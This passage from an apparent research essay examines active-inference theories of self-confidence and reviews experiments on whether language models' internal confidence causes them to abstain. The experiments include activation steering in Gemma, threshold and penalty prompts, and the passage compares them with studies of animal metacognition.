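To act in this way, a creature needs predictions about its own control. Someone tipping a watering can expects water to come out now and a healthier plant in a few weeks, and both depend on what they do. This is ordinary planning, and Deane says that a self requires more than choosing the policies with the lowest expected free energy. The creature must also estimate how far it can trust the model it uses to score those policies.

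Deane gives the example of someone learning a difficult piece of music. If they improve more slowly than expected, they feel bad, lose confidence in their plan to practice it, and turn to something easier. This needn't affect their general sense that they can get things done, which rests on much more evidence. *Losing Ourselves*, an earlier paper that Deane co-wrote, describes the self-model and emotion as parts of one process.

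Deane argues that all of this feels like something because the estimate gives each sensation a meaning for the creature. Every sensation, such as a racing heart or a missed step, bears on whether the creature's way of acting is working. On this view, feeling good or bad is the most basic part of experience, and perception and thought are built on top of it.

### The evidence from pain, detachment and psychedelics

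Some of Deane's evidence concerns how expectation changes what people feel. Patients who know they are receiving a painkiller get considerably more relief than patients who receive it without knowing. People who hear false feedback of a racing heart are more likely to see something neutral as fearful. These findings are consistent with the theory, but also with any other theory on which the brain uses its expectations to interpret bodily signals. They don't measure anyone's confidence in their own action model.

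Depersonalization is more relevant. People with this disorder feel detached from themselves, and the world can look flat to them. Deane suggests that they have lost confidence in all their plans, so that nothing around them seems to invite action. Experienced meditators show the reverse. By repeatedly bringing attention back to the breath, they learn to reduce the precision of urges, such as the urge to scratch an itch, and so gain control over impulses they would normally act on automatically. Both explanations are plausible, but they are inferences about computation from people's descriptions of their experience. An independent measure of precision would make them much stronger.

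Psychedelic drugs are a problem for the theory that consciousness depends on a model of oneself, because people who take 5-MeO-DMT, a very powerful one, sometimes report vivid experience with no sense of self. Deane replies that the drug loosens the brain's high-level expectations, so sensory signals the brain would normally have predicted reach higher levels of processing. The results of the person's own actions, and even of their thoughts, become unpredictable. The brain therefore stops treating itself as the cause of anything, and the sense of being an agent disappears. But strong feeling remains, often terror if the self dissolves partly and bliss if it dissolves completely. Deane takes this to show that the brain is still evaluating how well it is doing.

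This saves the theory but weakens its predictions. A general loss of control goes with flatness in depersonalization, terror in one kind of drug experience and bliss in another. Deane explains the bliss by arguing that when expectations relax, the person has no unmet needs left to suffer from, and the flood of sensory signals seems full of information. That may be right, but the theory can fit all three outcomes after the fact, so it predicts little until someone can measure the brain's estimate separately.

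Deane also concedes that the evaluation that remains may not count as self-consciousness, if that means being aware of oneself *as* oneself. The account then requires only that a system have an estimate that is in fact about its own control. This makes the account easier for AI agents to satisfy, since an agent could have such an estimate without any concept of "I".

To decide which animals qualify, Deane looks at *corollary discharge*, a prediction of what an animal's own movements will do to its senses. The nematode worm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons, uses it to stop its own movements from triggering reflexes. A bat compares each returning echo with the call it sent out to work out an object's size, speed and position. A hungry worm moves about at random, whereas hungry rodents, ants and bees return to places where they have found food. Deane thinks the worm is unlikely to be conscious,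 because nothing suggests that it uses corollary discharge to choose between longer plans.

### Does the estimate need a body?

Deane's creature has more or less confidence that it can meet the needs of its living body. Some related accounts also treat bodily changes as a sign of how confident to be. *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* describes the neuropsychologist Mark Solms's proposal that physiological arousal responds to changes in expected uncertainty. By sensing changes in heart rate, for example, the brain could track how much to trust its own predictions.

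*I like therefore I can, and I can therefore I like* (Krupnik, 2024) gives the body a similar role in a larger loop. Someone running for a bus has a plan that requires exertion. As their muscles use up oxygen and stored energy, their body moves away from its normal range, and they feel tired and slow down. In this model, feelings signal how the body is coping and adjust the person's *self-efficacy*, their confidence that they can achieve their goals. Self-efficacy then regulates the precision of the models that control the body. It is unclear how neurons would carry the emotional part of this signal.

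An AI agent could probably do without the gauge, since Hesp and colleagues' simulated rat computes its affective charge directly from its beliefs about routes. The needs are harder to replace. A shop's agent can fail at a task or exceed its budget, but it doesn't have to keep anything within limits to stay alive. An engineer could build a robot that has to look after its own battery and temperature, but whether that would satisfy the theory depends on whether the theory requires regulation, which a machine can do, or life. Deane wants the theory to help decide which other systems are conscious, and the paper's abstract mentions artificial ones, but Deane works through only animal cases in detail.

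### Confidence that the agent cannot inspect

Limanowski and Friston connect precision to the self in another way. They start from the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's theory that we feel like someone because we have a model of ourselves and don't notice that it is a model. Metzinger calls such a model *transparent*, like a window we look through without seeing the glass. A model becomes *opaque* when we notice that the mind is producing it, as when a dreamer realizes they are dreaming, or when someone sees a spot on the wall move with their eyes and recognizes it as an afterimage.

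Limanowski and Friston argue that opacity depends on attention, which active inference treats as adjusting the precision of signals. Higher levels of the brain perform a kind of mental action when they predict how reliable a lower-level signal will be and turn it up or down accordingly. We can do this to what we see and to much of what we believe about ourselves, such as our social standing, but not to our beliefs about what we are doing. A policy already includes expectations about how precise its consequences will be. To decide how much confidence to place in it, we would need a second policy, then a third to decide how much confidence to place in the second, and so on without end. Beliefs about one's own current action therefore stay transparent, and they underlie the most basic sense of self. For example, nobody can choose to see the blur that the brain suppresses during each quick eye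 movement.

This seems to conflict with the work of Hesp and colleagues, whose rat adjusts its confidence in its own action model on every trial. I think the conflict is mostly about what counts as an action.

The rat infers its precision from results rather than choosing it as it chooses a route. The inference stops at the level of the emotional state, so there is no regress. However, Hesp and colleagues describe the top-down adjustment of confidence as "internal action", and Limanowski and Friston would have to reject that description where the confidence concerns policies.

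If Limanowski and Friston are right, an agent may be unable to examine the confidence that governs its plans. An AI agent that answers poorly when asked how sure it is could still act on a good internal estimate. Fluent talk about its own confidence would not be evidence that it has such an estimate.

### A control signal need not be felt

None of these accounts explains why a system could not estimate its own reliability and act on the estimate without feeling anything. In *Born to act*, Krupnik (2025) accepts that an agent can pursue the states it prefers just by predicting them and picking the policy with the lowest expected free energy. Much of what people do is habitual and involves no desire or awareness.

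Bacteria are a clearer example. In his 2024 paper, Krupnik describes how *E. coli* tumbles to sample different directions, then swims in whichever one has more food or less poison. The cell also chemically adjusts the sensitivity of its receptors, which Krupnik compares to the control of precision. Few people would conclude that the cell feels confident, even though it explores, exploits what it finds and regulates how strongly it responds to its evidence.

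Defenders can reply that a bacterium has no plans. Its receptors act directly on the motor that moves it, and as Krupnik points out, it cannot put off acting. A honeybee, by contrast, can watch another bee's dance to the end before flying off to look for food. Deane would add that the estimate has to span many levels and timescales, and Limanowski and Friston would add that the system has to plan far enough ahead. These requirements exclude the bacterium by calling for a deeper and more flexible control system, but one can still ask why the workings of such a system should be felt. Limanowski and Friston acknowledge that the mechanism they describe also operates in unconscious processing.

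In a separate paper, *Attenuating oneself*, Limanowski and Friston treat experiences without a self as rare cases in which a system computes a self-model but doesn't have the experience of being a self. They are discussing systems that are already conscious, so this doesn't show that an unconscious machine could perform the full computation. It does mean that we can't infer the experience from the computation alone.

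### Five conditions

The accounts above suggest five conditions that an agent's confidence would have to meet to play the role they give it, whether or not anything is felt:

1. **The agent has an internal estimate of reliability.** Something inside it must vary with how likely its answers or plans are to succeed. All the accounts here require this, since precision is an estimate of reliability. A temperature fixed by a developer does not qualify.

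2. **The estimate causes the agent's choices.** This too is common to all of them, because precision does its work by changing what the system does or attends to. It is not enough that an observer can predict the agent's mistakes from its internal activity. If an experimenter raises or lowers the estimate and holds everything else constant, the agent's behavior should change.

3. **The estimate concerns the agent itself.** Hesp and colleagues and Deane require this, because their estimates are about the agent's own action model. Schwartenbeck and colleagues' version of precision can do without it, as the player whose offer disappears shows. If the shop's agent hesitates because the customer's request is ambiguous, it fails this condition. If it hesitates because it has often misread warranty records, it may pass.

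4. **The agent uses the estimate prospectively, weighing what an action would reveal against its cost.** This comes from expected free energy, so it applies to any account that has the agent plan in that way, including Hesp and colleagues' and Deane's. Policy precision on its own cannot meet it, because it only sharpens or flattens the choice between scores. An agent with a fixed confidence cut-off fails it too.

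5. **The estimate serves many tasks, and the agent revises it in the light of results.** Deane demands this most strongly, with an estimate that runs from single movements to life in general. Hesp and colleagues say that an agent could estimate its subjective fitness in any environment, although their rat has only one maze. If the shop's agent learns that it has given several customers the wrong date, it should become more careful with the next warranty, and perhaps with refunds as well.

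The first two conditions state in detail the premise that an internal estimate of confidence causes an AI agent to abstain or ask, and the third states the premise that this estimate is about the agent itself. The fourth covers only part of the premise about expected free energy, because an ordinary reward planner could also meet it. The fifth is an additional requirement that excludes an agent with a separate, fixed confidence signal for each kind of question.

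An agent could meet all five without having a body to look after. This would not matter for Hesp and colleagues' model, since their rat has no body either, but it might be decisive for Deane's theory, which is concerned with confidence about staying alive.

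## Abstention: does internal confidence cause it?

The first two conditions are that an agent has an internal estimate of reliability and that this estimate causes its choices. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues tested both in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). They measured a model's confidence when it could not abstain, and used that to predict when it would abstain if it could. Then they changed the model's internal activity to see whether its abstention changed too.

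### One set of questions, four phases

The questions came from SimpleQA, a collection of hard factual questions, such as who received a certain engineering award in 2010. Kumaran and colleagues gave each question four possible answers: the right one, a similar wrong one, a dissimilar wrong one, and one unrelated to the question. They used 1,000 questions for the experiment and another 1,000 for calibration. The experiment had four phases:

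1. The model picked an answer from 1 to 4 and could not abstain. Its confidence was the probability of the number it picked, rescaled to match its accuracy on the calibration questions. In a separate run, the researchers showed the model its own answer and asked for its verbal confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
2. The model saw the same questions again, but could now reply "5" to abstain.
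3. The researchers altered the internal activity of one model while it did the second task on 500 of the questions.
4. They told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a stated threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%.

The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Alibaba's Qwen 80B, none of which reasoned at length before answering. The researchers also tried Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, but excluded it because it abstained on only 4% of the questions. That is too few to analyze, so the exclusion is reasonable, but it means the results describe only models that abstain when invited to.

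The prompt in the second phase strongly invited models to abstain. It falsely warned that some questions might have no correct answer among the options, and added that it was better to be safe than sorry. A model might therefore abstain because it judged a question to be faulty, without doubting its own knowledge. These are different grounds for abstaining, and *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) reports that a score for whether a question can be answered at all does little to separate a model's right answers from its wrong ones.

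### A threshold on confidence

GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it did so on 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right. Kumaran and colleagues explain its choices with a two-stage model, in which GPT-4o first forms a degree of confidence and then compares it with a threshold:

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(T - C)/\tau}}$$

- C is the model's confidence in its answer, from the first phase.
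- T is the threshold, the confidence at which it is equally likely to answer or abstain.
- τ sets how gradual the change is. If τ were close to zero, the model would always abstain below the threshold and never above it.

For GPT-4o, the researchers estimated a threshold of about 77% and a τ of about 20 percentage points. With these values, the model would abstain 73% of the time at 57% confidence and 27% of the time at 97% confidence. This is the softmax rule from active inference applied to two options, with 1/τ in place of policy precision. But they fitted a single τ to all 1,000 questions, so the match with active inference gives no reason to think that GPT-4o estimates its own precision.

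The 77% threshold depends on including each question's difficulty in the equation. The coefficients that Kumaran and colleagues report for confidence alone give a threshold of 56%.

| Model | Right when it had to answer | Abstained when it could | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 77% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 38% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 74% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 68% |

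DeepSeek was the most accurate model and abstained the most, while Gemma was the least accurate and abstained the least. Differences in the models' abstention thresholds can explain this pattern but differences in their knowledge can't, which supports the two-stage model.

Within each model, confidence predicted abstention better than the alternatives did. The researchers measured fit with a pseudo-R², which is 0 for an equation that does no better than the overall abstention rate and 1 for one that predicts every choice with certainty. For GPT-4o, confidence alone scored 0.106, compared with 0.019 for difficulty, 0.005 for the availability of relevant text on Wikipedia, and 0.017 for the content of the question, which a separate program had summarized in ten numbers. The content comparison is a weak test of whether the model was responding to wording or topic, because the ten numbers captured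 only 23% of the variation in the program's full description of the questions.

A score of 0.106 is low, even if it is the best of the four. An equation that uses only the overall abstention rate gives GPT-4o's actual choice a probability of about 50% on a typical question. Adding confidence raises this to 54%, and adding verbal confidence and all the other measures raises it to 58%.

The way confidence was measured probably explains some of the shortfall. Adding a fifth option changes how a model spreads its probability over the other four, and GPT-4o's original answer remained the most probable of the four on only 82% of the questions. Confidence from the first phase is therefore an imperfect measure of the model's confidence when it abstained. But we would also expect a low score if much of GPT-4o's abstention had causes other than confidence.

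### What Gemma's activity contains before it answers

Verbal confidence was a worse guide to accuracy than token probabilities. On the discrimination scale, where 0.5 is useless and 1 is perfect, verbal confidence scored between 0.53 and 0.60 in the four models, and token-probability confidence scored between 0.63 and 0.75. Yet in every model, each measure improved predictions of abstention beyond what the other achieved alone. So a model's abstention is linked to some kind of self-assessment that its token probabilities don't fully reflect, although what that self-assessment is about is a separate question.

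Kumaran and colleagues looked inside Gemma for a common source of its token-probability confidence and its verbal confidence. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers for every token, called the token's *activity*. The researchers took the activity at the colon in "Answer:", just before the model picked an option in the first phase, and trained a simple formula to predict both kinds of confidence from it. The formula accounted for 58% of the variation in token-probability confidence and 39% in verbal confidence. Activity at the end of the question, before the options appeared, predicted neither, so the signal seems to arise as the model processes the options.

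This suggests that each measure captures part of one richer internal state. In related work on Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 2.5 7B, *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that a model works out its verbal confidence while answering and stores the result, rather than working it out only when someone requests it.

The state in Gemma, however, is a weak estimate of reliability. The best formula for predicting correctness from this activity had a discrimination score of 0.59. The activity predicted abstention much better, scoring 0.77 even after the researchers removed the contribution of the two confidence measures, which together scored 0.72. The remaining activity does not seem to be a more precise estimate of correctness, because the part of the activity that predicted correctness did not help predict abstention once the researchers had accounted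 for confidence.

Kumaran and colleagues don't establish what this extra information is. It could be a form of confidence that neither measure picks up, or a learned tendency to abstain when the options look a certain way, which would support the rival explanation. They found that difficulty, question content and the spread of probability over the four options did not account for it, but subtler cues still could.

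### Steering Gemma's confidence

Prediction can't establish that confidence causes abstention, so the third phase used *activation steering*, which means adding a chosen vector to a model's internal activity to see how its behavior changes. Kumaran and colleagues built their vector as follows:

1. They ran Gemma on the task with the abstain option and kept only the questions it answered correctly.
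2. For each one, they calculated a margin, which was the probability of the best answer minus the probability of abstaining.
3. They chose 25 questions with a high margin and 25 with a low margin, balanced so that neither group favored any of the four answer positions.
4. They averaged Gemma's activity at the last token of the prompt in each group. The difference between the averages was the high-confidence vector, and its reverse was the low-confidence vector.
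5. They added one vector or the other at a single layer while Gemma worked through 500 different questions. The additions were small, at most 6% of the size of the normal activity.

Without steering, Gemma abstained on about 28% of the questions. The strongest low-confidence steering raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest high-confidence steering lowered it to 7.0%.

The researchers then used a mediation analysis, a statistical method for dividing an effect among the routes it might take. One route was a shift of probability from the abstain option to the answers, which they treated as a change in confidence. The other was a change in policy, meaning that Gemma became more or less likely to abstain at the same level of confidence. They attributed 67% of the effect to the first route and 26% to the second. These shares are only rough, because the method left a direct effect equal to a further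 39% of the total. (In an equation of this kind, the parts need not add up to the whole.)

### Did the steering move confidence or the decision?

The margin used to build the vector measures how close Gemma came to abstaining. In the high-confidence group, the best answer had an average probability of 0.64 and the abstain option 0.12. In the low-confidence group, these were 0.29 and 0.27. A vector that separates these groups could represent doubt about the answer, but it could equally represent an inclination to abstain. It might even partly represent an inclination to say "5", since that was always the number for abstaining. If steering with the vector makes Gemma abstain more often, that is therefore only weak evidence that doubt causes abstention.

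The mediation analysis has the same problem, more severely. Gemma always gave its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the margin, the best answer's probability minus the abstain option's, fell below zero. The main mediator is the change in this margin, so finding that most of the effect passes through it is close to finding that Gemma abstains when abstaining becomes its most probable reply. Before steering, the best answer averaged 0.37 and the abstain option 0.25, so moving seven percentage points from the best answer to the abstain option would be enough to flip the choice on an average question. Kumaran and colleagues also note that confidence in the answers rose as confidence in abstaining fell, but this tends to happen anyway because the five probabilities sum to one.

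Three points can be made in reply. The researchers chose to take the vector from the abstention task because steering vectors usually work best in the setting they come from. The two groups also differed by 35 points in their answers, compared with 15 in the abstain option. And the steering worked best around layer 31, halfway through the model, so it was not simply adding probability to the final output.

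The last reply is weaker than it sounds, because a decision can also form halfway through a model's layers. In later work on the same model, Kumaran found that the eventual decision to abstain was easiest to read from layer 32.

As steering cut the share of questions Gemma answered from 93% to 33.5%, its accuracy on those questions rose only from 53.7% to 59.2%. If the vector lowered a good estimate of reliability, Gemma should have withheld its worst answers first, leaving answers that were clearly more accurate. The small rise is compatible with a real but poor estimate. It is also compatible with a general push toward abstaining, which would still leave the answers Gemma had most strongly favored over abstaining.

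The experiment shows that a fairly small change inside Gemma controls how often it abstains. It is much weaker evidence that the change works by altering an estimate that Gemma then uses to decide, and the 67% figure should not count as evidence for this.

### A vector that cannot contain the abstain option

One improvement is to build the vector before the model can abstain. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, did this with a newer model, Gemma 4 31B. The model first answered a question and rated its confidence, before any mention of abstaining. Later it saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a fictitious user or say "I don't know".

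Kumaran built two vectors from the model's activity immediately after it answered. One was the difference in activity between answers with high and low verbal confidence, and the other was the difference between answers with high and low token-probability confidence. The vectors partly overlapped, so Kumaran removed the shared component from each and added what remained to the model's activity while it made the later decision.

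Both vectors changed how often Gemma 4 abstained. Steering toward low verbal confidence increased abstention more than steering toward high verbal confidence reduced it, perhaps because Gemma 4 abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering. These results are better evidence than the original experiment provides, because the model had no option to abstain when it produced the activity used to build the vectors. The result for token probabilities is particularly useful because that vector came from differences in how much probability the model gave its answer.

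The steering test doesn't settle whether confidence causes abstention, however. Right after Gemma 4 answered, and before it had seen any request to commit or abstain, a simple formula could predict its later decision from its internal activity with a discrimination score of 0.94. The score for predicting whether the answer was correct was only 0.66. The activity also fell into two clusters, and the smaller one contained 15.7% of the cases, almost exactly the share on which the model later abstained. The model seems to have been either ready to stand by its answer or ready to drop it, rather than somewhere on a smooth scale of confidence. The verbal-confidence vector may have changed that readiness instead of the model's confidence. The steering test also used only 200 questions and one model, so it needs repeating.

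The behavioral part of this study comes closest to replicating the earlier results on newer models. Besides Gemma 4, it covered Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and Qwen 3 235B, as well as four models that reason before answering (Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 Think, GPT-oss-120B and a reasoning version of Qwen 3 235B). On every test, every model abstained more often after a wrong answer than after a right one, by 3 to 26 percentage points. The models that do not reason first still did so when a neutral prompt dropped the cautionary wording, although they abstained less overall. The misleading warning therefore does not fully explain the earlier results.

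### Following a stated threshold

In the fourth phase of the original study, the researchers set the threshold themselves. They told each model to silently estimate the probability that its answer was right, and to give the answer only if that probability was above the threshold. Otherwise, the model was to reply "5", which in this phase meant asking a better-informed model for help.

Abstention rose with the threshold in all four models. For GPT-4o, the stated threshold and the model's own confidence had about equal influence. The threshold at which it was equally likely to answer or abstain was roughly:

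$$T_{50} = 1.80 \times C - 97.6$$

A model that followed the instruction exactly would switch from answering to abstaining where the threshold equals its confidence. GPT-4o switched at a threshold of about 46% when its confidence was 80%, and at about 10% when its confidence was 60%, so it was far more cautious than instructed.

Kumaran and colleagues take the figure of 1.80 to mean that GPT-4o gave its own confidence nearly twice as much weight as the threshold. The figures were 1.49 for Qwen, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 0.66 for Gemma. But the weight also depends on how the researchers measured confidence. Calibration pulled GPT-4o's probabilities strongly toward the middle of the scale. If the model's internal estimate is more spread out than the calibrated one, the measured weight would be above 1 even if the model gave its estimate and the threshold equal weight.

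At low thresholds, GPT-4o did not follow its instructions, however its confidence is measured. Moon (2026) points out in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that when GPT-4o was told to abstain only if its confidence was below 10%, it abstained on 47% of the questions. It should have answered all of them, because each question had four options, one of them right, so the best option must have had at least a 25% chance.

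Gemma needed a different prompt to do the task. With GPT-4o's prompt, it abstained on fewer than 5% of the questions at every threshold below 80%. The researchers then had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and chose the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. They did not select for a gradual rise in abstention at thresholds below 100%, so that rise is still informative, but it describes Gemma's behavior under unusually favorable wording.

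Kumaran and colleagues also argue that the threshold changes only the decision rule, not the underlying confidence. Their evidence is that confidence from the first phase predicted abstention at every threshold. But they measured that confidence in a separate run with no threshold in the prompt, so the threshold could not have altered it. Confidence measured in the fourth phase itself did depend on the threshold. They interpret this as the probabilities reflecting the decision, which is plausible, but the data don't rule out that the instruction also changed the underlying confidence.

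### Responding to the cost of a mistake

Outside an experiment, people rarely give an agent a threshold. They are more likely to say that mistakes are expensive. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether models respond to this, with a method they call RiskEval. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost λ points, and abstaining scored zero. The researchers stated these scores in the prompt and raised λ from 0.1 to 100. As under the scoring that Kalai and colleagues proposed, answering beats abstaining only when the model's confidence C is high enough:

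$$C > \frac{\lambda}{1 + \lambda}$$

The confidence required to answer is 50% when a mistake loses one point, 91% when it loses ten, and 99% when it loses a hundred. The models were never given the formula for these thresholds.

Wang and colleagues tested ten models: GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3n, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Next in a reasoning version, and DeepSeek-V3.2 with and without reasoning. The questions ranged from school arithmetic to Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set written by experts. The models' abstention rates and stated confidence hardly changed as the penalty rose. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of ten or more, the models answered or abstained as their stated confidence implied they should on only 12% to 62% of the questions.

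The basic prompt asked the models for their "best answer", which may have encouraged them to answer rather than abstain. But a second version, which told them to abstain if they were not confident enough, made almost no difference.

When the researchers applied the formula themselves, using each model's stated confidence, the scores improved. On the hard set, GPT-5-nano's adjusted average score rose from −0.69 to almost zero, and Gemini 3 Flash's from −0.52 to −0.17. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models often have useful information about their own uncertainty but don't act on it.

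The improvement is weaker evidence for this than it seems. At a penalty of 100, the formula rejects nearly every answer, and an agent that always abstained would have scored zero, better than any of the ten models did even with the formula. The models' stated confidence was also far too high. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 89%, with a typical gap of about 50 points between confidence and accuracy. RiskEval therefore shows clearly that these models did not respond to the stakes, but it is less clear that they had reliable confidence estimates to act on. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model's internal probability might fit its choices better than the number it states.

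### Why these are different abilities

A shop could tell its AI agent to give a warranty date only when it is more than 80% sure. Or it could say that a wrong date does four times as much harm as a right one does good. The two instructions call for the same behavior, since the expected harm equals the expected good at 80% confidence. With the second, though, the agent has to work out the 80% threshold itself before comparing its confidence with it.

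An agent could therefore follow thresholds and still ignore stakes. That could explain why the results of Kumaran and colleagues differ from those of Wang and colleagues, but the studies also used different models, questions and wording, which could explain the difference too.

Moon's experiments suggest that failure to calculate the threshold is only part of the problem. Moon tested 12 versions of four small open models (OLMo 2, OLMo 3, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3) with prompts that stated both the scoring rule and the threshold. At a threshold of 75%, the models abstained on 20% of the questions. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, the higher threshold made the models abstain slightly *less*. On 40% of the questions, one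 version of OLMo 3 abstained at one threshold but answered at a stricter one, which an agent with stable confidence could not do while following the rule.

Moon also ran a test that didn't require self-knowledge. Moon showed each model its own answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give that answer at a certain threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means applying it perfectly, the small models averaged 0.04. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31. But when they had to rely on their own confidence, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention by only about three points. Comparing two given numbers and applying a threshold to one's own answer therefore seem to be separate skills as well.

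Larger models are sometimes more responsive. Moon describes a case study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four still scored worse than if they had never answered. Wu and colleagues, whom Moon also cites, found that frontier models refused more often as the penalty grew, and chose better when the researchers split the decision into steps. Models from 2026 can still need an outside rule for when to abstain. In a pilot for *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna chose a legal ruling on 60% of the questions that had no correct option, and its stated confidence in those choices averaged 91%. Its confidence was somewhat informative, since discarding every answer below 90% removed many of these mistakes, but the researchers needed labeled examples to find that cut-off.

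### An estimate and its causal role

A weak form of the first condition has reasonable support. All four models in the original study had a measure of confidence that separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance, and the decoding results place a source for it inside Gemma before it answers. But the quality varies a lot between models, with token-probability confidence having a discrimination score of 0.75 in GPT-4o and 0.63 in Gemma 3. The strongest evidence for an estimate therefore comes from GPT-4o, whose internal activity the researchers could not examine, while the first steering experiment used Gemma 3, which had the poorest estimate of the four.

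The second condition has direct causal support only from Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. The Gemma 4 experiment makes it likely that something related to confidence forms while the model answers a question and influences whether it abstains later. It is still unclear whether this is an estimate of reliability or a readiness to commit. A stronger test would take a vector from a task without an abstain option, as Kumaran did, and check that it also changes other choices that should depend on confidence, such as how much the model would bet on its answer. The vector should not change choices that depend on something else, such as refusing to explain how to make a poison.

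An agent that doesn't respond to stakes can still meet both conditions, because confidence can cause it to abstain even if its cut-off is fixed. Its failure to respond to stakes counts against the fourth condition.

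## Learned heuristics as the rival explanation

Steering can change how often Gemma abstains, but those experiments did not establish that it does so by changing an estimate of the model's own reliability. The rival explanation attributes abstaining, delegating and asking to learned heuristics, without assuming any such estimate. But researchers use "heuristic" for several different things, and not all of them are alternatives to confidence as an explanation.

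Suppose the shop's AI agent passes a question about an unusual dishwasher to the service department. It may be responding to *cues in the question*, such as a long model number, because questions with long model numbers often ended in a handover during training. It may be responding to *cues in its own processing*, such as a weak response to the brand name inside the network, or roughly equal probabilities for several dates. Or it may have a *fixed response tendency*, such as handing customers over regardless of what they ask.

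### Which heuristics compete with confidence?

The most serious rival explanation is that agents respond to cues in the question rather than to what they know. For example, an agent might delegate a question about a machine's warranty because the question includes a model number. It would then delegate even if it had learned the warranty terms in training.

Even so, a question's topic can be good evidence about one's own reliability. A doctor who often misreads X-rays should expect to misread the next one, even before looking at it. The topic helps the doctor estimate their own reliability, though only crudely, because the estimate is the same for every X-ray. A question cue is a rival explanation to confidence when it triggers the response directly, or when the agent relies on it regardless of its own record on such questions.

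Cues in processing are different, because people seem to use them to judge their own knowledge. A *feeling of knowing* is the sense that one could produce an answer that hasn't yet come to mind. Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, had people decide very quickly whether to recall the answer to an arithmetic problem or work it out. People tended to choose recall once the numbers were familiar, even when a different arithmetic sign made it a problem they had never solved, so their feeling of knowing came from the familiarity of the question rather than from the answer.

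Familiarity misled them there, but it usually works, since people tend to know more about things they have met often. They still seem to have been estimating what they knew, just as someone who judges distance partly by haze is still estimating distance when a clear day makes a mountain look nearer. *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty* uses the term *procedural metacognition* for this kind of monitoring, in which an animal follows simple rules, such as looking for more information when something is hard to remember, without having to represent the rule. To count as procedural metacognition, the monitoring must rely on cues from inside the animal.

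Fixed response tendencies are a more limited rival to confidence as an explanation. When Moon added a line about the form of the reply, small models abstained far more often, although the line contained no information about the questions. A tendency like this can explain how often an agent abstains, but if it applies equally to every question, it can't explain why the agent abstains on some questions and not others. It acts like a threshold, which can be badly placed even when the agent's confidence estimate is good.

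The way a behavior was trained doesn't show what triggers it now. A developer could measure a model's uncertainty, use the measurements to choose examples for training it to ask questions, and end up with a model that asks whenever a prompt contains the wording those examples had in common.

### Animals that decline hard tests

Psychologists have argued over the same problem in animals since 1995, when the first study of this kind appeared. Researchers trained a bottlenose dolphin to press one paddle after a tone of 2,100 Hz and another after any tone from 1,200 to 2,099 Hz. Then they added a third paddle, which replaced the current trial with a very easy one. The dolphin rarely used it after low tones, but used it more often as the tones approached 2,100 Hz, where it made most of its mistakes.

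Hampton (2009), in *Multiple demonstrations of metacognition in nonhumans*, shows that this result does little to establish that an animal knows when it is unsure, even though it looks that way. The paper distinguishes *private* mechanisms, which use an animal's special access to its own cognitive states, from *public* ones, which use information that anyone could observe. If a colleague asks whether you remember the title of B. F. Skinner's first book, you have to search your memory, which nobody else can do for you. If a friend asks whether you could answer a six-year-old's question about psychology, you can rely on your training and on what six-year-olds tend to ask, so your friend could predict the result about as well as you could.

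Hampton finds three public explanations for the dolphin's behavior:

- **Cues in the environment.** The dolphin may have learned that tones in a certain range seldom brought a reward. Testing it with a new range, such as 3,100 Hz against lower tones, would show whether it had to learn the difficult tones all over again.
- **Cues in its own behavior.** Animals often waver when they don't know what to do. The dolphin could have learned to press the third paddle whenever it had hesitated for a long time.
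- **Response competition.** On a difficult trial, neither of the main responses is strong, so the third may win by default.

The wavering dolphin is a borderline case. An observer can see its hesitation, but the hesitation also depends on what the dolphin knows, so the dolphin could base an estimate on it, as people do with familiarity.

Response competition is a particular problem for research on language models. In the abstention experiments, the option to abstain shared a fixed total of probability with the answers. If a model spreads its probability thinly over the answers, abstaining can be the most probable option even if nothing in the model has assessed how reliable any answer is.

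Hampton's 2001 experiment excludes most of these explanations. A monkey saw an image and, after a delay, chose whether to take a memory test. A right answer earned a favorite food, while declining the test earned a guaranteed but less desirable one. The monkey chose before seeing the test, so it couldn't rely on its hesitation over the options, and the test answers weren't yet available to compete with the option to decline. On some trials the monkeys had to take the test, and they were less accurate on those than on the tests they had chosen.

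When Hampton showed no image, the monkeys overwhelmingly declined the test. They also declined more often after longer delays. The images were new every day, so the monkeys could not have learned to decline in response to particular ones. Hampton considers whether the monkeys noticed if they were in an attentive state, perhaps from their posture, but this fits poorly with the trials without an image, because the image itself would have to trigger the attentive state. By elimination, a private mechanism seems the most likely, although Hampton accepts it only tentatively.

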